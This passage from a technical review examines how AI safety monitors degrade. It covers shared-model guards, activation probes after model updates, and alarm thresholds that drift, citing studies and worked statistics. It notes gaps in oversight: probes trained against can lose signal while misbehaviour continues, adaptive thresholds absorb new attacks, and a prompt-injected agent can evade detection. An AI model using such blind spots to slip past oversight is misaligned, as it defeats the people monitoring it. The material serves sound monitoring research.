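The last column is the most relevant for anyone who wants a second opinion. When the first agent failed, a copy of the same model succeeded 8% of the time and a model from another vendor 13%, which is still low. The different model from the same vendor succeeded only 3% of the time. It was smaller and weaker, and failed half of all missions. After Bhardwaj and colleagues adjusted for how often each agent failed, its failures were less closely linked to the first agent's than a copy's were, but it failed too often to help much. When the models already differed, changing the vendor as well had no consistent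 effect.

The 90% comes from two working agents, so it doesn't estimate how often a monitor misses harm when it shares a model with the agent it monitors. Judging an answer is a different task from producing one, and a model can sometimes recognise a mistake it would have made itself. The second agent also had to work with what the first handed over, so a bad handover could cause both to fail. Bad handovers can't fully explain the overlap, though, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar one, about 83%, between two copies that received the mission separately and never saw each other's output.

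The warning against multiplying probabilities also applies to an agent and its guard. If a shop's agent gives dangerous advice in 2% of replies, and its guard misses 10% of dangerous replies in general, the shop can't conclude that 0.2% of replies are both dangerous and unflagged. The figure could approach 2% if the guard tends to miss exactly the mistakes this agent makes. The shop can estimate the true figure only by running the agent and guard together and having people check a sample of the replies the guard passed.

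Replacing an agent's model can leave the agent and its guard running on the same model without anyone intending it. Suppose the shop's agent and guard run on models from two vendors, and one vendor retires the agent's model. The shop chooses a replacement based on price and quality, and happens to pick the model the guard runs on. The guard hasn't changed, and its test results on other models' text are as good as before, but it now has to find mistakes made by the same model it uses.

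## Whether an activation probe still recognises harm after an update

An activation probe is designed to depend on the agent's model, whereas a guard model may only happen to share it. Duan notes that a probe costs less than a second guard model, adds little delay and reads internal states that never appear in the text. However, an update can change those states.

### How a linear probe scores a prompt

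As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A linear probe takes the hidden state at one layer, for a single token or averaged over several, and computes a score:

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*.

Here *x* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in *x* by its weight and adds up the results. The developer chooses the weights so that harmful training examples score high and harmless ones score low. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that only movement along *w* affects the score, so an update that moves a hidden state perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged.

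A probe's weights are meaningful only in the coordinates of the model it was trained on. The thousandth number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the thousandth number in another's. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state length. The probes ran without errors but did no better than chance. A probe is more likely to keep working after an update that starts from the old model's weights, because training then starts from the old coordinates.

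### Swaps that rule out the old probe

A probe can only score hidden states of the length it was trained on, so a probe with 4,096 weights can't score a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. Shire and Kim left the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 out of their tests because this length, called the hidden size, differs between the two. Moving to a larger model in the same family can also change the hidden size, which is 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B.

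Vendors usually don't expose a hosted model's activations, so a team that moves from its own machines to a vendor's service can no longer use its probe. The vendor can still run its own probes. Kramár and colleagues, whom Shire and Kim cite, say that their findings informed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. When a vendor runs the probes, it also decides what they look for and when to recheck them.

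### Duan's test of twelve updates

Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in their instruction-tuned versions, and then froze the probes. They covered four monitoring tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful prompts against harmless ones.
- **Privacy:** text with personal information against text without it.
- **Refusal:** unsafe requests against safe ones that resemble them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", from a test set called XSTest.
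- **High stakes:** high-stakes against low-stakes prompts on the same topics, generated from templates.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, for general instructions, safe refusals and the removal of personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA safety fine-tune. Duan tested six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different subsample. The full design had 2,880 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample, but three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

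Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells qualified. A *big drop* is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. An *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
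| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, since at any value from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization overall stayed below 7% and each kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35%. Merged and unmerged adapters failed in almost the same cells, so the failures seem to come from the change in the weights rather than how they are served. Duan suggests that quantization leaves the hidden states largely in place because its designers aim to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

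The 2,520 cells provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they come from four tasks on two models and the same vulnerable combinations tended to fail under every adapter.

The rate of big drops also varied about sevenfold between tasks:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
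| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuned models alone, privacy probes therefore had a big drop in at least 82% of cells. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tunes retrained how the model handles personal information. The privacy probes also started closest to the 0.70 line, so a smaller loss was enough to count as a failure. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always make its probe unreliable, since the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after the safety fine-tunes.

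A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger loss in detection that a deployer would notice. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 10 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts. Probes on the model's replies may also degrade more than probes on prompts. In a check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for replies and 0.030 for prompts.

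### Lost signals and moved signals

A probe can fail after an update because the model's activations no longer separate harmful from harmless content, or because they separate them along a different direction.

Suppose safe prompts form a cloud centred on (−1, 0) and harmful prompts form one centred on (1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 uses only the first coordinate. Harmful prompts score 1 on average, safe prompts score −1, and the AUROC is 0.92.

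An update then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so harmful prompts now centre on (0, 1) and safe ones on (0, −1). The first coordinate averages 0 for both classes, so the old probe does no better than chance. The classes are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with *w* = (0, 1) scores 0.92, the same as the old probe before the update. If the update had instead moved both classes to the same place, no choice of weights would separate them.

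Smaller rotations do less damage. Tsatsos gives the formula for clouds of this kind. If their centres are *d* standard deviations apart and the update rotates them by an angle *θ*, the old probe's AUROC is Φ(*d* cos *θ* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example *d* is 2:

| Rotation | Separation that the old probe keeps | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
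| 0° | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A deployer can find out which kind of failure has occurred by training a new probe on the updated model. If the new probe works well where the old one fails, the model still represents the distinction, but along a different direction. Duan tried this in 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so this was the case in most of them.

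### Repairing a probe without labels

Training a new probe requires labelled examples. When the signal has only moved, Duan proposes a repair that needs none:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, and record both hidden states for each prompt.
2. Fit a matrix *A* that maps each new hidden state close to the old one.
3. From then on, multiply every new hidden state by *A* before giving it to the old probe.

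In the two-dimensional example, *A* is a quarter turn that takes each prompt's new position back to its old one. Anyone can work out *A* by comparing each prompt's two positions, without knowing which prompts are harmful.

Duan tested this realignment on 216 cells. In 105 the probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment succeeded in the other 111. Success required only recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70, but the actual results were much better. Repaired privacy probes reached at best 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes also returned to their original level. The matching matters, because shuffling the pairs or using a random rotation gave worse results than no repair.

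Realignment needs hidden states from the old model, so a deployer should record them before deleting the old weights. It may also work less well in other settings. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *Fighting the drift*, which tracked frozen probes through the later training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but it sometimes fell well short of the new probe or even did worse than the frozen one. Shire and Kim also found in their own tests that a realigned probe can keep its AUROC but have the wrong false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

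### Predicting which probes will fail

A deployer with dozens of probes may want to know which to recheck first. Duan trained predictors on facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes. Duan then compared these predictors with lookup tables of average losses, such as the average for each combination of update and layer. The figures below are rank correlations, which equal 1 when the predicted order of losses matches the real order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

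| What the predictor had never seen | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan had set a target of beating the tables by 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictor did so in three. It missed the target on the unseen model, the test that matches the situation of any deployer who uses neither Gemma-2-2B nor Qwen2.5-7B. When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, following the predictor's order caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler orders did. Duan recommends the predictor only for deciding what to recheck first, so a probe with a low predicted risk still needs measuring.

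### Probes that survived larger updates

Tsatsos got a much more encouraging result from updates that sound more drastic. The study trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, in this case fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

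| Base model | Old probe on base | Old / new probe on distilled model | Old / new probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 0.938 / 0.948 |

The old probe's AUROC never fell by more than 0.011, or by more than 0.015 on a second set of prompts, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. This is possible because a large turn can have a small effect on AUROC. In the two-dimensional example, a 30-degree turn lowers it by only about 0.03. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, somewhat more than expected from the angle. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions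 that don't affect the score.

The angle poorly predicted which probes would lose accuracy. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating prompts that begin with "How" from other prompts, rotated by similar amounts.

Shire and Kim found that rankings were similarly stable. Across their eighteen tests of published updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria, not even the one whose false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%.

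### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Tsatsos mainly compares the old probe's performance on the new model with its performance on the old model. But the new models separated the classes better, so the old probe could keep its AUROC and still trail a new probe by up to 0.033. *Fighting the drift* measures the gap between the old probe and a new one, and reports that most of it appeared after the supervised fine-tuning stage. *The base case*, another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, reports that rankings survive post-training, which is compatible with the finding in *Fighting the drift*.

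Accuracy can also fall while AUROC stays steady, because only accuracy depends on a cut-off. This may explain why Das and Fioretto found lower accuracy at most layers when they moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, while Shire and Kim saw AUROC rise slightly after the same model change.

Neither point explains Duan's large losses of AUROC relative to the old model. The choice of task explains some of them, since privacy probes account for 360 of the 768 big drops and the more reassuring studies tested only harmful requests. But Duan's harmfulness probes also had big drops in at least half of the fine-tuned cells. The choice of layer explains little. Tsatsos picked layers where the probe worked well on the old model, as did Shire and Kim, while Duan counted all six, good or bad. But when Shire and Kim checked every second layer for their first group of updates, Duan's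 two AUROC limits flagged only 2 of 156 cells.

The position at which the probe reads the prompt is a more likely cause. Duan's probes read the hidden state at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Fine-tuning on replies could plausibly change that state more than others. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged the whole prompt or message. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, one update that had raised AUROC by 0.003 lowered it by 0.048, just short of a big drop. They also chose new layers and probe settings for that test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position.

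The kind of fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because probes lost a median of only 0.009 when Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA, about a quarter of Duan's figure. Shire and Kim regard the difference as unexplained. The pattern across tasks is also uncertain. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, the source of Duan's most stable monitor, and fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos's standard probes still lost between 0.05 and 0.10 on average, so deployers can't assume that refusal probes are safe to leave unchanged after an update.

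All of these studies are preprints or submissions under review. Their tests of successor models and fine-tunes used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish how a probe behaves when a company updates a much larger commercial model.

### Probes for unrelated models

Bakker and Louizos offer a way around different coordinates and hidden sizes. They choose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe each new prompt by its angle to every anchor:

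angle = arccos( *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) ),

where *u* and *v* are the hidden states of the prompt and the anchor, joined across all layers. With 600 anchors, every model yields 600 numbers per prompt, whatever its hidden size. Rotating all the hidden states together leaves the angles unchanged, so the quarter turn in the example would do no harm. The deployer needs the new model's activations but no labels. Anchored probes also held up better than standard ones after LoRA and QLoRA updates.

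The results depend heavily on the new model. The table gives AUROC for recognising unsafe replies to prompts from two datasets. For the transfers, Bakker and Louizos picked the source model whose probe had worked best on the other models in their original group of six.

| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Transferred within the original six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
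| Transferred to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Transferred to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Transferred to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures for the last three models are noisy because at most 4.8% of their replies were unsafe. A test on mathematics gives clearer evidence of failure. A transferred probe could barely predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem correctly (AUROC 0.524), while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe couldn't use it, even with the anchors.

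*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that probes transferred successfully between small and large models. Leask and Al Moubayed rebuild a probe's direction from as few as ten of the model's own activations, so no rotation, stretching or shift of the whole activation space affects the probe.

### Harm and the appearance of harm

A probe that performs as well after an update as before may never have recognised harm very well. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the text classifier scored 0.728 and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On the second set of prompts, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that merely sounded harmful,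 and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

A probe's scores can also become misleading if the developer uses them in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies models that learn to lower a probe's score and notes that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

A probe that correctly recognises harmful requests doesn't show whether the model will refuse them. Shire and Kim describe a third anonymous submission, on compressed models, in which a frozen probe's AUROC held up but didn't guarantee that the model still refused the requests. Compression is the kind of update that degraded Duan's probes least, but an operator that also relies on the model's refusals would have to test those separately after compression.

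## Whether the alarm threshold still holds after an update

A model update can move a probe's scores across the alarm threshold without changing how the probe ranks inputs. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so a deployer who checks nothing else will miss the shift.

### One ranking, different numbers of alarms

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. Harmful prompts score 3 on average with the same spread, so the probe catches 75% of them, and its AUROC is 0.983. The service receives a million benign prompts a day. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score, benign or harmful, in the same way and the threshold stays at 2.326.

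| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | False alarms per day | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10,000 | 75% |
| Raised by 1 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 95% |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.04% | 440 | 37% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 6.0% | 60,000 | 93% |
| Halved, then raised by 1 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 64% |

The ranking is the same in every row, so the AUROC stays at 0.983. In the last row, the average benign score has risen but the false-positive rate has fallen, because the scores are closer together. A deployer therefore can't predict the number of alarms from the average score alone.

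*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated the same effect on artificial scores. Shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to guessing.

### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim looked for such shifts in public model updates. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model to recognise harmful prompts, using the layer where the probe ranked prompts best. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a stored set of benign prompts reached it, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. They therefore repeated each test with five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split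 to set the threshold and the other to measure the result.

A probe failed closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and failed open if the rate fell to half or less. The probe failed closed in ten of the 18 tests and failed open in one, and its rate stayed between these limits in the other seven. The table shows results from seven of the 18 tests.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, old → new | Change in AUROC |
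|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| OLMo-2-7B to its first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.0030 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | −0.0002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.0040 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first fine-tuned version to the next | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | +0.0004 |
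| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.0043 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over the 1,000 divisions.) In the last row, the probe lost half its detections, much as it would if every score in the worked example fell by 1. AUROC fell by only about half a percentage point in both cases, so you could not tell from AUROC that the first probe now flags far too much and the other far too little.

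Detection rose in all ten tests that failed closed, so a team that tracks only how many attacks its monitor catches could mistake this failure for an improvement.

The alarm threshold may not hold after an update even if the old and new models have similar activations. Shire and Kim compared the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using a standard similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Every layer scored at least 0.993, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

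The overall rate can also stay steady while the prompts the probe flags change. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe prompts in XSTest that only sound alarming. Similarly, the shop's fraud monitor could keep its 1% rate while flagging twice as many honest customers who write angrily.

In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on different kinds of data. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, it was 21 times its target. Longer training did not make the problem worse, although they had predicted that it would. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful, but they haven't shown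 that this is the cause. They trained only one model on each dataset, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the threshold needs to be measured again even if the vendor says the new version is safer.

### Differences between the two phases

Shire and Kim ran their tests in two phases of nine. Eight failed closed in Phase 1, while in Phase 2 two failed closed and one failed open. It is tempting to conclude that turning a base model into a chat model disturbs a threshold more than replacing one chat model with the next. The comparison can't support this, because several other things differed too:

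- **Input format.** In Phase 1, both models received plain text. In Phase 2, chat models received their usual chat format, and the probe averaged only over the user's message.
- **Prompts.** Phase 1 mostly used a dataset called Aegis 2.0, and Phase 2 used only another, WildGuardMix.
- **Selection.** A written rule determined the Phase 2 updates in advance. No such rule survives for Phase 1.

The input format may matter a good deal. Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with last-position probes, and also used new layers and settings. In the repeat, none of the tests failed closed, but two that had not failed open before did.

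*The base case* offers better evidence for the tempting conclusion. As Shire and Kim note, it found that updates to base models moved a threshold more than updates to post-trained models did.

Shire and Kim registered many predictions in their own code repository, though not in a public registry. They did not register predictions for the counts of failures, and they chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first Phase 1 scores. Before they had any Phase 2 evaluation scores, they registered a prediction of how well a simple model would explain the changes in that phase. Of the 107 registered predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, and the rest were unsupported, refuted or undecided. At least 16 of the 24 failed because the real effect was smaller than predicted.

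The failure counts also depend on the target false-positive rate. With a threshold set for 5%, only five tests failed closed and one failed open. That doesn't make a looser threshold safer, because the same shift in scores can add more false alarms. In the worked example, raising every score by 1 multiplies a 1% rate by 9.2, adding 82,000 false alarms a day, and a 5% rate by only 5.2, adding 210,000.

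### Estimating the new rate without labels

The model that Shire and Kim registered assumes that an update changes only two things about the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. It converts each old score *s* into a predicted new one:

*s*′ = *μ*₁ + (*s* − *μ*₀) × *σ*₁/*σ*₀.

Here *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are those after it. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of predicted scores at or above the threshold.

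They tested this on 63 Phase 2 cells, each a combination of one update and one layer. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 cells, compared with 46 for a version that allowed only the mean to change. In the 22 cells where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was that accurate in 17 and the mean-only version in 9, so changes in spread are part of the problem. However, the model can't forecast the rate before an update, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts.

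To get a check that a deployer can use, Shire and Kim took the means and standard deviations from the stored benign prompts alone and assumed that the scores follow a normal curve. The estimated change in the false-positive rate at threshold *T* is then

*G* = Q( (*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁ ) / Q( (*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀ ),

where Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The check raises a warning if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. If every score in the worked example rises by 1, *G* is 0.092/0.010, or about 9.2.

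They compared this with other checks on 156 Phase 1 cells. About two thirds of the cells were damaged, meaning the real rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, *G* | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
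| Rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting the stored prompts works about as well as the formula. The formula is more useful when few prompts are available, because a 1% threshold set from 200 prompts depends on only two of them. Shire and Kim predicted that with 200 prompts the formula would distinguish damaged from undamaged cells better than counting, and it did.

The 156 cells come from only seven updates, and the check did badly on some of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, about three layers were damaged on average, and the check caught about one. The normal curve is also only an approximation. In eight of the nine Phase 1 tests, very high scores on benign prompts were more common with the new model than a normal curve would predict.

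A larger problem is that both the formula and the count use only benign prompts, so they miss changes in harmful scores. Suppose an update leaves the benign scores in the worked example unchanged but lowers the average harmful score from 3 to 2. The false-positive rate stays at 1% and *G* stays at 1, but detection falls from 75% to 37%. AUROC drops from 0.983 to 0.921, which counts as a big drop by Duan's criteria. A deployer should therefore still check AUROC, which requires labelled harmful prompts. These prompts are also needed because contaminated reference data or a hostile update can defeat checks that use no labels.

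### Re-setting the threshold

If the benign scores have changed, the simplest repair is to keep the same probe and recalculate the threshold. The deployer runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and picks a threshold that 1% of their scores reach. In the nine Phase 1 tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

To re-set the alarm threshold after an update, the deployer must have kept the benign prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used. The prompts also have to resemble the benign traffic the monitor was approved for. *The base case* found that a threshold re-set on benign inputs from another population missed the target false-alarm rate.

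A single re-set is less accurate than those averages suggest. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many benign examples a deployer needs:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² *p*),

where *p* is the target false-positive rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error, at roughly 95% confidence.

| Target rate | Within 50% of target | Within 10% of target |
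|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 400,000 |

By this rule, resetting the threshold once with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target gives a relative error of up to 63%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. This is still far better than 15%, but a team with a small review budget would want more prompts.

Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but does not always restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral test with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it at the old threshold, and 35.1% once the threshold was re-set. On the other dataset, detection fell from 71.3% before the same update to 62.6% after the re-set. In the other seven Phase 1 tests, detection after the re-set was close to its old level or above it.

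How much accuracy a new threshold can recover depends on how the update changed the scores. In Varshney's experiment, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift in the scores, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the harmful signal became weaker relative to the noise. With a weaker signal, any threshold that restores the old detection rate also causes more false alarms, so the deployer needs a better probe.

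### Live traffic and realignment

A deployer without stored prompts might try to set the new threshold from live traffic. One method, quantile transfer, keeps the share of traffic that scores above the threshold the same. If 2% scored above the old threshold, the deployer sets the new one so that 2% scores above it too. This worked well in the Phase 1 tests as long as harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic, but the method would make the monitor more permissive during a wave of attacks. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the false-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts.

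The probe rescales its input using the average and spread of each activation, so another method recalculates these on the new model. Shire and Kim had trained the probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. With the same balance, the false-positive rate after this repair was between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 99% benign, it was 4.7 to 24 times its target, worse than no repair in eight of nine tests.

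Some monitors avoid one-off repairs by adjusting their thresholds continuously. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule, which changes the threshold *q* after every item:

new *q* = *q* + *η*(*e* − *α*).

Here *e* is 1 if the item set off an alarm and 0 if it did not, *α* is the target alarm rate, and *η* sets how fast the threshold moves. With *α* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each item that doesn't set off an alarm lowers it by 0.0005.

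Suppose all scores jump by 1 and stay there. Atarmla proves that the total number of extra alarms then differs from 1/*η*, which is 20 here, by at most one. After those alarms, the threshold has risen by about 1 and the alarm rate is back at 1%. This is convenient if a harmless model update caused the jump, but the rule reacts the same way if the cause is a new kind of fraud. A slow rise is even harder to notice. If scores increase by 0.0001 per item, the alarm rate goes from 1% to 1.2% and stays there, however high the scores eventually get. An on-target alarm rate therefore shows only that the rule is working. Re-setting the threshold at the time of the update, using prompts known to be benign, avoids this problem.

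Realignment, Duan's method of mapping the new model's activations back to the old ones, doesn't reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim tried it with two kinds of map in the same 18 tests and on nine fine-tuned models. AUROC met Duan's criteria every time, but it had also done so without realignment. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with a map that only rotates and shifts the activations. A deployer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

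### Thresholds for an agent's tasks

A threshold can be wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors with good AUROC on unchanged models. One monitor combined activations with text features to recognise high-stakes prompts, and had an AUROC of 0.957. With its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of high-stakes prompts. Another monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of refusals with the same false-alarm limit.

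The results were much worse for an agent that might follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.922, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, but their rates were 18.7% and 20.0% because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and used one small Qwen model, so these figures are weak evidence about other agents. They do show that the false alarm rate can be double its target even without an update.

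AUROC can fall even when a monitor performs better at its alarm threshold. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms.

Gao asks whether there are enough benign examples to set a threshold, whether any threshold separates harmful from benign cases well enough, and whether the threshold carries over from the calibration data to actual use. All three questions must be asked again after a model update.

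A deployer needs a minimum number of benign examples to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* independent benign examples, the chance that more than 5% of future benign cases will exceed it is at most 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance falls below 5% at *n* = 59. If the limit is 1% of future benign cases instead of 5%, the minimum is 299. One of the four test sets had only 23 suitable examples, so Gao set no threshold, even though the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

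A monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls has several chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If the checks are independent and each has a false-positive rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A new model that makes more calls per task will therefore trigger false alarms on more tasks, and a test on single prompts will miss this. Suppose a refund agent's old model made five tool calls per request and the new one makes ten. With a false-positive rate of 1% per call, the share of honest requests that set off an alarm rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, although the monitor is as accurate on each call as before.

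*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, an example from outside language-model safety. Its threshold was supposed to limit false alarms to 5%. When the calibration treated each short window of sensor data separately, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on each machine's whole history kept the average between 2.1% and 3.4%, provided that the calibration and monitored machines came from the same population.

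### Other detectors with thresholds

The arithmetic of the worked example applies to any detector that compares a score with a threshold. Shire and Kim tested a small neural network in place of their linear probe. The false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine Phase 1 tests with the network and in eight with the probe. Resetting the threshold worked for both.

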